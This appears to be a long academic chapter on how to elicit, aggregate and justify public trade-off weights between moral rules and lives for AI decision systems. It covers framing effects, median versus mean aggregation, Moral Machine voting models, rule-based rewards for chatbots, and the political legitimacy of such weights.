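When λ changes between two descriptions, the designer has to decide whether the system's behavior should change too. Consent is a plausible reason to treat people differently. Someone who volunteers for a war has accepted a risk that a conscript has not, and this matters to some degree in many moral theories. The order of the questions, or the choice between "save" and "kill" for the same outcome, is not a reason to treat the people at risk differently. A system that reproduced these effects would act differently in identical situations because of how someone had described them.

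Arbitrary influences can strongly affect choices when the options differ little. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), 130 people repeatedly chose which of two groups of hostages to save. The groups were always equal in size, and their members appeared on screen inside the spots of two dice. For 30 rounds, feedback from a program marked the group with fewer spots as "correct" for some participants and the group with more spots as "correct" for others. Participants kept using the learned rule in 20 further rounds without feedback, though it had no moral content. In a second experiment, the groups in the later rounds differed in size, and participants preferred to save the larger group when the learned rule favoured the smaller one.

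This suggests that earlier questions can influence later answers, though feedback about which answers are correct is a much stronger influence than ordinary question order. The effect on λ would probably be greatest near the indifference point. Randomising the order prevents one fixed sequence from biasing the whole sample, but the investigator should also compare the groups that saw different orders. If people who start with two lives at stake have a median λ of 6, and people who start with 100 have a median of 12, an average of 9 would hide the difference.

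Wording has similar effects. In the dispute over driverless cars, a less favourable description of equal treatment reduced support for it. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* also cites work by Capraro and Rand, who found that people in economic games tend to choose whichever option the instructions present as moral. The gap between the abstract and concrete scenarios in Ryazanov and colleagues' experiments is harder to classify, because the scenarios differed both in how detailed they were and in whether the deaths were a means or a side effect.

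Showing people both descriptions helps to separate the two kinds of shift. In the war dilemma, everyone judged two frames, and 78% answered them differently. The changes also went in a sensible direction. Among participants whose answers could have broken the pattern, 62% never chose to kill more members of a group (civilians or soldiers) when that group was unwilling than when it was willing. Caviola and colleagues' participants, by contrast, mostly stopped distinguishing between a case and a rule once they noticed they were doing so.

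Even after comparing two situations, participants may give a rule a different weight in each without a good reason. If they notice that one sentence has changed, they may infer that the researchers expect a different answer. The investigator should ask them directly whether the change ought to matter, and why. Some will defend distinctions that a designer has other reasons to reject, such as giving less weight to foreigners.

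### What to do with a weight that varies

The simplest remedy is to use λ only in the setting where it was measured. Bénabou and colleagues recommend this for conflicts between ends and means, and note that learning how people resolve such conflicts in autonomous driving requires studying driving. A hospital system would then need its own survey, with separate questions about lying to a patient and breaking a confidence. This is not enough, because the weight can also vary within a setting. In the war dilemma, the exchange rate was about two thirds higher when the soldiers had volunteered, so a designer who asked only about conscripts would have the wrong weight for volunteers.

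Making λ depend on the relevant features, such as who consented and how many people will survive, deals with that problem. In the war dilemma, civilian support for the war multiplies the baseline rate by about 0.78, and volunteer soldiers multiply it by about 1.67. If the two effects are independent, the rate when both groups are willing should be about 1.6 soldiers per civilian at equal numbers of survivors. Guzmán and colleagues did not test that combination, so asking a new sample about it would show whether the model predicts a case it was not fitted to. An investigator can run the same kind of test in any domain by fitting the model without one setting, predicting the answers there, and comparing the error with that of a single average weight.

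The number of features limits this approach. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, so an investigator has to assume that most features do not interact. The system must also recognise the features when it acts. A mistake about whether someone consented could change the weight as much as a mistake about the number of lives. If a language model makes this judgment, it may have context effects of its own.

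A range is more accurate than a single weight when the designer can't identify why the weight varies or the system can't observe the cause. Suppose a system knows that equal numbers of soldiers and civilians will survive, but not who is willing. The three frames give a range of 0.98 to 2.1. An action that saves three soldiers for each civilian killed passes at every weight in the range, and one that saves 0.9 fails at every weight. If the action saves 1.5, the verdict depends on whether the soldiers volunteered, so the system should find that out or refer the decision to a human. If the system instead used the midpoint of about 1.5 as its weight, it would be indifferent in this case, even though learning whether the soldiers volunteered would settle the verdict.

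Ranges work less well when the weight varies for arbitrary reasons. If λ is 6 with one wording and 12 with another, nothing about the situation determines which value the system should use. The investigator should first try to reduce the gap by testing several neutral wordings and letting respondents reconsider their conflicting answers. Any remaining gap is uncertainty about the respondents' own view. The designer should report it separately from sampling error, because recruiting more people will not reduce it.

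## Combining many people's weights and putting them into an AI objective

A system that applies the same λ to everyone needs a single number, but people who think carefully about the same survey can still disagree. Suppose that 60% of a population has λ = 2 and the other 40% has λ = 50, and ignore the uncertainty in each person's weight. The result then depends on how the designer combines them:

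| Method | Combined λ | Break the rule to save ten? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.2 | No |
| Geometric mean | 7.2 | Yes |
| Mean of 1/λ, converted back | 3.2 | Yes |
| Median | 2 | Yes |

The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the weights. The mean of 1/λ averages how many violations each person would accept to save one life (0.5 for the majority and 0.02 for the minority). λ and 1/λ express the same trade-off, but the ordinary mean gives a different result depending on which one the survey measures. The geometric mean and the median give the same trade-off either way.

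A single absolutist, whose weight λ is infinite, makes both the mean and the geometric mean infinite. If that weight is capped, the cap largely determines the mean, as it does with survey respondents who refuse every trade. The median stays at 2 as long as more than half of the population has a weight of 2.

### The case for the median

Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, discuss the same problem for environmental harms, such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using a gallon of gasoline. They favour the median as a starting point because it limits any one person's influence and gives people no reason to exaggerate. In a group of 1,000, someone can raise the mean by 10 by adding 10,000 to their stated weight, but a person already above the median can't raise it by naming a higher number.

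For a single rule, the median also gives the same answer as a majority vote in every case, since most people accept a violation exactly when the number saved exceeds the median weight. The minority therefore loses every dispute. In the example, the two groups disagree in 47 cases, those where a violation would save between 3 and 49 people. The minority gets its way in none of them under the median, 5 under the geometric mean and 19 under the mean. Nineteen is 40% of the cases, which matches the minority's share of the population, so the mean has some appeal if people answer honestly and emergencies of every size are equally common.

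When there are several rules, the medians can contradict one another. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three voters:

| | Gallons of gasoline as bad as clearing an acre of forest | Bags of trash as bad as a gallon | Bags of trash as bad as an acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter is consistent, but by the medians an acre is worth 300 bags when compared directly and 400 bags when converted through gasoline (200 × 2). An AI designer would have the same problem after taking separate medians for the trade-offs between lies and lives, thefts and lives, and lies and thefts. Measuring every rule in lives removes the contradiction, because the two λs then fix the rate between lies and thefts. That rate may still differ from the median of people's direct answers.

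Another solution is to choose the consistent set of rates closest to everyone's answers, as Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016) do in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*. If closeness is measured by the plain difference between numbers, the result for these voters is 1.5 bags of trash per gallon of gasoline. Measuring the forest in a unit 10,000 times smaller changes this to 2 bags, even though the voters' views on gasoline and trash are the same. Using the difference between logarithms prevents the choice of unit from affecting the result, so it is safer when the units of violation are arbitrary.

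The result also depends on how the designer divides wrongs into rules. In a case adapted from another of their examples, an act both deceives a patient and breaks a confidence. One respondent gives these wrongs weights of 2 and 1, another gives 1 and 2, and a third gives 1 and 1. The median total weight is 3, but the median weight for each wrong is 1, so a system that adds the separate medians would give the act a penalty of only 2.

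### Voting with models of the voters

Instead of combining weights, a system could let people vote on each case. There is no time to poll the public when a car's brakes fail, so in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed using models to predict how each person would vote. They fitted a separate linear model to each of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, using about 18 million answers in total and 23 features, such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally.

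Running 1.3 million models would also take too long, so the researchers averaged all the voters' coefficients in advance. The car then chooses the option with the highest score under the averaged model. They prove that nearly every common voting rule would choose the same option if that model described the electorate. This proof offers limited reassurance, because the averaging has already replaced the voters' different values with a single set of values and some random noise.

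In a more useful empirical check, the researchers drew voters at random, used each one's model to rank the options, and combined the rankings by Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. The averaged model picked the same winner as this vote in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. The check doesn't show that the individual models were accurate, and each came from only about 14 answers. In the researchers' simulations with ten features, learned models chose the same winner as the true ones 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4% after 100.

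Averaging coefficients also gives consistent people more influence, since their coefficients are larger. Suppose the 60% majority has coefficients of 0.4 per life and −0.8 per violation, and the minority has 0.04 and −2. The averages are 0.256 and −1.28, which gives λ = 5. If the minority answers ten times as consistently, its coefficients become 0.4 and −20, and λ rises to 21.2. Everyone's own λ is unchanged, but the system now refuses to break the rule to save ten people. A designer who wants each person to count equally should therefore calculate every person's λ before combining them, or take a vote among the individual models' choices.

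A later paper, *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), extends the theory and warns that people should not be able to gain by lying about their preferences or by voting more than once, which is easy to do on a public website.

### Minorities under averaging

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how this kind of averaging affects a minority. They assume that there are two groups and that everyone within a group agrees. Each group reports a vector of preference weights, rescaled to length 1 so that a group gains no advantage from answering more consistently. The system then averages the vectors, weighting each by its group's size.

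Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller fraction of disputes than its share of the population, and that fraction shrinks as the angle between the two groups' vectors grows. In this model, the fraction equals the angle between the majority's vector and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups. A 40% minority wins about 39% of disputes when the groups are 60° apart, 37% at 90° and about a quarter at 150°.

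These figures assume that the differences between options are equally likely to point in every direction, which may not hold in real cases. For the two groups with λ = 2 and λ = 50, the vectors are only 25° apart, and under this assumption the minority should win almost exactly 40% of disputes. But the averaged vector gives a λ of about 3.4. If each case involves one violation and saves between 3 and 49 people, the minority wins only when three lives are at stake, which is one of the 47 possible cases. A designer should therefore measure how often each group wins in the cases the system will face.

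Strategic answers make things worse for the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that moves the average exactly to its true preference. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group could do better by changing its report. No stable outcome exists if the groups are similar in size and their preferences are nearly opposite. For a 40% minority, this happens once the preferences are about 138° apart.

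Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group don't need to coordinate if they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Respondents to a single academic survey rarely know either. The result is more worrying for a public poll that a company repeats every year and uses to update its product.

Taking the median of each coefficient removes the incentive to lie in this model, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. A random dictatorship draws one person and applies that person's preferences to everyone. It also removes the incentive to lie, and each group's chance of deciding is proportional to its size. In the example, the whole system would get λ = 2 with probability 60% and λ = 50 with probability 40%. Feffer and colleagues note the long-standing objection that this leaves too much to chance for momentous decisions. They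 suggest that, since no formula will reconcile the groups, the groups should also discuss their disagreement.

### When everyone agrees and the system does not

Under the weak Pareto principle, if everyone prefers A to B, the group should too. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) shows that a system can violate this principle by adjusting people's weights to the context. In the paper's framework, several moral theories score each action, and each theory's weight is the share of people who favour it. The system then lowers a theory's weight, separately for each action, wherever the circumstances make the theory's verdict unreliable.

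In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either a room full of insulin or an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its results, starts with a weight of 0.6. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows useful rules where they exist and calculates results elsewhere, starts with 0.4. Both theories prefer saving the insulin. The robot has little computing power, so it trusts calculated results less than rules. For the insulin, both theories depend on calculation, and their relative weights stay the same. For the patient, the two-level theory can apply a simple rule about saving lives, so its weight rises:

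| | Score for insulin | Weight | Score for patient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.6 | |

The robot saves the patient, although both theories rank the insulin higher. Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. In the best-known case, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley, had higher admission rates than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall. This was largely because women were more likely than men to apply to departments with low admission rates.

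The comparison explains the reversal but doesn't fully justify it, because an admission rate has a natural zero and a moral theory's score may not. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores leaves its ranking and the gap between its scores unchanged, but the totals become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the robot saves the insulin. Its choice therefore depends on where each theory's zero happens to be. A designer can avoid this by adjusting the weights once for the whole decision and using them for every option. λ can still vary between situations, and a unanimously preferred option is always chosen.

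### Matching the units

A combined weight in lives can't be used directly in an objective that scores outcomes with a learned model, because the model's scores aren't in lives. The simplest conversion is to find how many points the model gives for saving λ lives and subtract that many for each violation. This works for one violation but can fail for several. Suppose λ = 5, and the model gives 0.3 points for saving 5 people and 0.55 for saving 12. Two violations subtract 0.6, so the system would not commit them to save 12 people, although the formula in lives gives 12 − 10 = 2, which is positive. Converting the model's score back into lives before subtracting λ for each violation avoids the error.

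Another option is to rescale every objective to a common range. In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) did this for a simulated traffic light. They trained a separate network for each goal, such as reducing stops, and rescaled its predictions for the two possible actions to numbers between 0 and 1. Approaching drivers then voted on the goals, and the weights were either proportional to the votes or given entirely to the goal with the most votes. The method suits goals with no common unit, but the rescaling flattens large differences. An advantage of 5 units scores 0.993 and an advantage of 50 scores almost exactly 1, so if the units were lives, the system would barely distinguish saving 5 people from saving 50.

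### Finding the decisions that change

Before using the system, the designer should run it across the whole plausible range of λ and list the decisions that flip. The range should cover the different ways of combining people as well as the sampling error, which in the example means at least 2 to 21.2. When there are only two options, the switch point is the number of extra lives divided by the number of extra violations. Here are four invented decisions for a flood-rescue system that can take private boats without permission:

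| Decision | Extra lives | Boats taken | Takes the boats if λ is below | Between λ = 2 and λ = 21.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a stranded bus | 30 | 1 | 30 | Always takes it |
| Clear a hospital ward | 24 | 3 | 8 | Flips |
| Reach a family of six | 6 | 1 | 6 | Flips |
| Reach one person | 1 | 1 | 1 | Never takes it |

The designer can ignore the disagreement about λ for the bus and the single person. For the hospital ward, the choice between the geometric mean and the ordinary mean decides whether the system acts, so someone should make that choice openly or leave such cases to a human. The share of decisions that flip is not enough by itself to show how much the disagreement matters, because a few flips may involve most of the lives. Freedman and colleagues found that nearly equal weights hardly changed their kidney matches, but they used the weights only to break ties.

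A system that plans several steps ahead or learns from rewards must be run in full at each of several penalty values. Division gives the penalty at which the system switches between known options, but a different penalty may lead it to a plan that nobody listed, such as waiting until more people are in danger.

### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI has developed a close relative of the blended objective for training chatbots. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start with a reward model, a program trained on human comparisons to score how helpful a response is. They add a weighted sum of features that record whether the response follows the developers' rules:

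total reward = helpfulness score + Σ w(i) × φ(i)

Each feature φ(i) is a number describing the response to a given request, and w(i) is its weight. Many features come from simple statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's request". A separate language model judges each statement, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes the feature. Other features combine several statements into an overall class, such as ideal or unacceptable. If φ(i) measures a violation, w(i) should be negative, and −w(i) serves as λ in units of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot on the total.

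The researchers fitted the weights to rankings that followed from their own written policy. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, they might generate one perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one response containing the forbidden material. The policy determines which is best and which is worst, so nobody had to compare them. The researchers then looked for weights that would make the total reward rank the responses in that order. They also labelled 518 responses by hand, but only to improve the instructions for the model that judges the statements.

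Mu and colleagues used no public survey to set these weights. They assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on a policy, and they leave its design outside the paper. They prefer explicit rules to annotators' opinions for a practical reason. In one of their experiments, some annotators favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. On a measure that combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests, the rule-based method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety judgments and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone.

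A ranking gives less information about a weight than a survey of trade-offs would. Suppose the reward model gives a polite refusal 1 point and a detailed answer to a dangerous request 3 points. Any penalty above 2 points on the dangerous answer puts the refusal first, so the ranking sets only a lower limit, much like the answers of a respondent who refuses every trade. How far the penalty exceeds 2 depends on the other examples and the fitting method. The exact penalty matters little if the chatbot should never give the dangerous answer, but it matters more for milder faults, because nobody has said how much extra helpfulness would make up for, say, a slightly judgmental tone. Researchers could ask the public that question and use the answers in place of the developers' rankings.

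### Asking the finished system the survey's questions

Errors can enter at any stage of this process, so the last check is to give the finished system the same questions that people answered. If the designer set λ = 7 and the system first breaks the rule at 20 lives, the outcome model, the detection of violations or the training has changed the trade-off.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on general-purpose language models in *Who Gets the Kidney?*. They took 14 choices between two kidney patients from an earlier study of people and gave each model the full set 60 times. The models mostly agreed with the human majority in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but often disagreed with it about patients with dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more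 when nothing else differed, but departed from people's choices when age or drinking differed too. A survey that varied one feature at a time would have missed this last disagreement, which is about how much each feature counts against the others.

The models were also much more uniform than people. About 17% of human answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% for eight of the models. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a way to express indecision, such as flipping a coin, the models rarely used it. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions often brought the models closer to people on both counts, though their indecision still didn't fully match people's.

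Uniform answers are not in themselves a fault in a system with a single λ, because its formula gives the same verdict every time. With λ = 2, the system would always break the rule to save ten people, even though 40% of the population objects. The designer should compare the system's switch point with the intended weight and report the human split separately. Uniform answers are a more serious problem in a model that advises doctors, who may take a confident answer as a sign that people agree.

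A model that passes the test on one set of questions may make different trade-offs in another context. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 language models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, then changed the descriptions. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family or friends. Nearly every model became more likely to choose the option that breaks the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept to the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

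The 132 people in their survey shifted in the same direction. They shifted most when family or friends were involved (12 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8 points), whereas most models responded most to the benefits. The models that agreed best with people on the original dilemmas did not always shift most like people. GPT-4o mini matched people's verdict on 65% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts had a correlation of only 0.28 with theirs when the victims became family or friends.

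The differences between individual models are uncertain because the human survey covered only 20 dilemmas. With so few, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance. If the respondents were split evenly among the four versions of each dilemma, about 33 people judged each version, and the sampling error in a single shift would be as large as the average shift. The evidence that models react to context is much stronger, since it comes from 302 dilemmas with repeated answers.

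A designer may not want to copy every shift in human weights. More vivid language about the same suffering gives no obvious reason to change λ, but a duty to one's own child might. Sauter and Schirmer strengthened or weakened the reaction in one small model by altering its internal activity, which lowered its scores on general tests by one to three percentage points. The designer should therefore decide in advance which changes of context ought to matter, and include in the test both changes that should matter and changes that should not.

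The test should also include decisions the system carries out, at least in simulation. Dickerson and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' stated moral beliefs differed from their choices, so a model that gives the right λ in a survey may still use a different one when it controls the boats.

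## Whether elicited weights have moral and political authority

A system can reproduce the public's λ exactly and still act wrongly, because the public may be mistaken. Even if the weight is correct, a developer may have no right to impose it on people who never agreed to it. Moral and political authority therefore need separate arguments, and evidence for one may do little to support the other.

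### From what people judge to what a system should do

A survey of trade-off weights shows only what people think. To conclude from it how a system should act, a designer also needs a premise that connects people's opinions with what is right. Suppose a careful survey finds a median λ of 5 for the rule against killing. The designer could infer that most people think it right to kill one person to save six, but would need that further premise to conclude that a system should do it.

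The simplest such premise is that an act is right if most people think it is. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) reject this premise in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* because some preferences should not shape policy however popular they are. They cite trolley studies in which many people favoured compatriots over foreigners and some discriminated by race, social class or disability. The belief that women should be subordinate to men once had very wide support.

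A weaker premise is that majority opinion is evidence of what is right. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows how strong this evidence can be. If 1,001 people judge a case independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority is wrong about 99.9% of the time, and a larger sample makes error even more likely. The philosopher Peter Singer suspects such a bias because he thinks our intuitions about cases probably derive from discarded religious systems and outdated customs.

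Singer would set such intuitions aside and rely on moral theory. Savulescu and colleagues answer that moral theories also rest partly on the intuitions of a small number of philosophers, who are prone to framing effects too. Ignoring the public would therefore leave the problem in place while counting fewer people's intuitions. This is a good reason to consult the public, but it doesn't show that the public's answers are reliable, so they still need testing.

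### Testing judgments against principles

The most developed way to do so is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls outlined in 1951. A person compares their considered judgments about cases with general principles, and revises whichever has less support until the two fit together. Someone might accept diverting a trolley to save five people but refuse to let a surgeon kill one patient to save five others. No single λ fits both answers. They can keep both if they find a principle that distinguishes the cases, such as that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, but otherwise they have to give up one of them.

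People who start from different judgments may end up with different principles, so reflective equilibrium doesn't directly produce a policy. Savulescu and colleagues adapt it for public decisions as Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP). Researchers first discard any of the public's answers that depend on the wording, the order of the questions or a passing mood, and check that respondents represent the population, understand the facts and have time to reflect.

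Where possible, researchers also compare what people say with what they do. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do. (Some of that gap may reflect who takes the test, since women who would continue the pregnancy have less reason to take it. Evidence from behaviour needs filtering too.)

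Policymakers then compare the remaining judgments with several moral theories, with help from ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public. They don't try to settle which theory is true. A judgment gains support when more theories agree with it, and the policymakers drop any judgment that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. The result goes into the ordinary democratic process. Savulescu and colleagues apply the method to three preferences from the Moral Machine:

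| Public preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | Rejects | Supports | Supports |
| Save the young | Rejects | Supports | Probably supports if the age gap is large |
| Save women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Contractualism here means choosing the policy that people would want if they did not know which person in the emergency they would be. On this basis, a self-driving car should consider the number of people at risk and ignore their gender, while age needs further deliberation.

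The filtering in this example was too lenient. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine's results robust partly because people gave the same answers to written and pictorial versions of the dilemmas. But Bigman and Gray found that nearly everyone chose to treat men and women equally when they could, so the preference for saving women should have been rejected at the first stage. Checking the preference against the theories exposed the mistake, but this check would miss a similar mistake in a weight that some of the theories support.

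The theories also disagree most about λ itself. Utilitarians set it at 1 in the killing case. A contractualist would reach the same figure, because someone who might be any of the people involved has a better chance of surviving if the system kills one to save two. A strict Kantian would make λ infinite. A median of 5 matches none of these, although a threshold deontologist could accept it. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread judgment that some theories support and others reject, but they also argue that public attitudes should count for more where reasonable people disagree. Theory would then set the range and the public would choose a point within it, much as Ellis's legislator picks a speed limit. This is probably the best moral case for an elicited weight, though it makes 5 a reasonable choice rather than the only correct one.

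The weight also has authority only over the kind of trade-off that respondents considered. In standard health economics, preventing about 1,000 cases of a very mild lifelong ailment is worth as much as preventing one death at age 20. If a designer combined that rate with a λ of 5 lives, the system would kill someone to prevent a little over 5,000 mild ailments. Many philosophers deny that any number of trivial harms can outweigh a death, and claim that common sense agrees with them. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) tested the claim about common sense in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, using a representative sample of 389 people in the UK. About 44% did not always give priority to the more severe condition even when the groups were the same size. Among the rest, only a fifth gave answers consistent with adding up small harms without limit, while more than half accepted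 adding them up only within limits.

### Criticism of the Moral Machine as ethics

The bioethicist John Harris objects to the whole exercise because he thinks a preference, however common, is the wrong kind of reason for letting someone die. In passages that Savulescu and colleagues quote, he calls the Moral Machine work "useless" and the idea that citizens or companies might decide who dies on the basis of sampled preferences "outrageous in the extreme". According to *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics*, Harris holds that justice requires treating people's claims to a long and good life equally. But he has not always thought age irrelevant, since he also proposed the "fair innings" argument, which gives priority to people who have not yet had a normal lifespan.

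Awad and colleagues claimed less than this suggests. They offered the three strongest preferences (for humans, for larger groups and for the young) as "building blocks for discussions of universal machine ethics", even if policymakers eventually rejected them. Harris's objection is stronger against Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system, in which the car acts on predicted votes without anyone checking them against a principle.

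The strength of a preference is a poor way to choose even a starting point for discussion. In the Moral Machine's Eastern group of countries, people cared more about sparing those who obeyed the law than about sparing the young, so the strongest preferences vary by region. The survey also left out considerations that people might have thought important. Savulescu and colleagues note that Awad and colleagues did not report whether responsibility for creating the risk, which Harris emphasises, should matter.

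### Whether a rule can have a price

A deontologist can object even to a perfectly filtered weight. Asking how many lives would justify a killing assumes that some number would. A judge who names the bribe she would accept has already given up her integrity, even if nobody could afford to pay it. Similarly, someone who names a number of lives that would justify killing an innocent person may have stopped treating that person as having a right not to be killed, whether they set λ at 5 or 5,000.

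The usual reply is that any agent that acts under risk reveals a trade-off weight through its choices. Savulescu and colleagues mention that researchers could infer a value of life from the point at which doctors limit treatment, or from what governments spend to prevent road deaths. Suppose a medical delivery robot takes a shortcut that saves one extra life in every 10,000 trips and kills a pedestrian in one of every million. Its choice implies a λ below 100. An infinite λ would rule out every trip, because any trip carries some risk of killing someone.

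This reply shows that a system has to accept some risk of causing harm, but not that it must assign a finite penalty to deliberate harm. A government can build roads on which it knows some people will die and still forbid surgeons to kill patients for their organs. A designer can likewise give the robot a finite penalty for risk and prohibit any plan that succeeds only if someone dies. The robot's behaviour would then reveal a finite penalty for accidental killing, but only a lower bound on the penalty for deliberate killing.

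Public bodies already combine prices with limits of this kind. The Dutch health institute judges a treatment cost-effective up to €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 per year of healthy life gained, depending on how severe the illness is. Patients with the mildest conditions have no claim on public money that could pay for life-saving treatment. However, these figures put a price on medical benefits, which can be provided without deliberately harming anyone.

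### A public body that refused to offset victims

In 2016, the German transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical rules for driverless cars. A former constitutional judge led the commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The same rule continues: "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another."

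The rule then allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable", though accounts of the report often leave this out. It adds that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not. The commission reconciles these statements by pointing out that nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers program a car. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, it was in the interest of even those it later kills, as with a compulsory vaccine that harms a few people nobody could have identified beforehand.

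A member of the commission makes the same distinction in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006 that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. The passengers on such a plane are identifiable, whereas a car's programming applies to people nobody has yet identified.

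The condition that the risk must fall equally is hard to meet. Suppose 100 emergencies a year each threaten five people in a car, which could save them by swerving into a lone cyclist. A rule of swerving would save 500 people a year and kill 100. If people all drove equally often and all cycled equally often, everyone would be safer. But people who only cycle would face a new danger and gain nothing, so they would have no reason to accept the rule. A survey of λ can't reveal this problem, because the problem depends on who usually travels by car and who usually cycles.

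The commission did not extend the argument to sacrificing one person to save several, which it says a car may not do. It classifies any killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong. In the blended objective, this makes λ infinite when the victim would otherwise be safe. Where several people are already in imminent danger, the commission thought it might be reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people, but its members did not fully agree and asked for further study.

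The commission drew its authority from its appointment by a minister and from German constitutional law, not from public opinion. It acknowledged that the ban on sacrificing innocent people is controversial but said lawmakers should observe it. If a constitution bars an ordinary majority from overriding a right, survey results can't override it either.

### Whose answers, and what they agreed to

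Developers who want people's answers have to decide whom to ask. The research on kidney allocation that Keswani and colleagues review shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Kidney specialists give priority to medical factors and prefer to leave social ones to policymakers. Patients in the UK and Australia thought both kinds of factor were relevant but disagreed about how to balance them. In another study, ethicists, health professionals and members of the public favoured significantly different policies.

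Professionals, affected people and the general public have authority over different questions. Professionals know best what an action is likely to cause, so they should estimate the outcomes. People who live with a condition or face a risk know more about how bad it is. Neither group has a special claim to decide how much good should justify breaking a rule that protects everyone, which is a better question for the public as a whole. A single survey that mixes these questions gives some respondents influence over matters they know little about.

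Respondents also need the relevant facts. Savulescu and colleagues report research in which people always chose to save non-disabled people over disabled people, even when the disability was mild. Most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled, and disabled people often report being highly satisfied with their lives. A weight based on these answers would build a factual mistake into the system, and recruiting more respondents would not remove it.

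Even a well-informed answer is not consent to a policy, because someone may sincerely endorse a weight for society and still refuse to live under it. In an earlier study by the Moral Machine team, 76% of participants preferred that driverless cars save the most lives. But on a scale from 1 to 100, they rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their families at 19, compared with 50 for one that protected them. They were also less likely to buy a car if the government required it to save the most lives.

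In Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney allocation, 17 of the 20 participants wanted cautious use of AI with substantial human oversight. A developer who used their choices to train a system that allocated kidneys by itself would be using their weights without their permission.

If each car owner set the weight, the owners would have consented to it, but the pedestrians their cars might hit would not. Savulescu and colleagues expect most owners to protect themselves and their families, which would leave everyone less safe. They hold that a democratic policy gets its legitimacy from public participation, for example in electing lawmakers, and that agreement with public preferences is a further reason in its favour. A survey of those preferences can inform the democratic process but not replace it.

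### Developers, deliberation and written principles

The simplest alternative is for developers to choose the weights, as Mu and colleagues did for their rule-based rewards. This is quick and makes clear who is responsible, but the developer profits from the product. A penalty that makes the system refuse more often may drive customers away, so outsiders have reason to doubt a low penalty even if it is right.

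Deliberation gives people time to learn the facts and hear from those who would bear the risk. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare CREP with referendums, which often give only a coarse answer and miss the reasoning behind it. A designer could not learn from a vote for λ = 5 whether the number should change when the victim consents. But deliberation takes time, and its results can soon be out of date. Many of the teams that OpenAI funded to test democratic methods found that public opinion changed frequently, sometimes from day to day.

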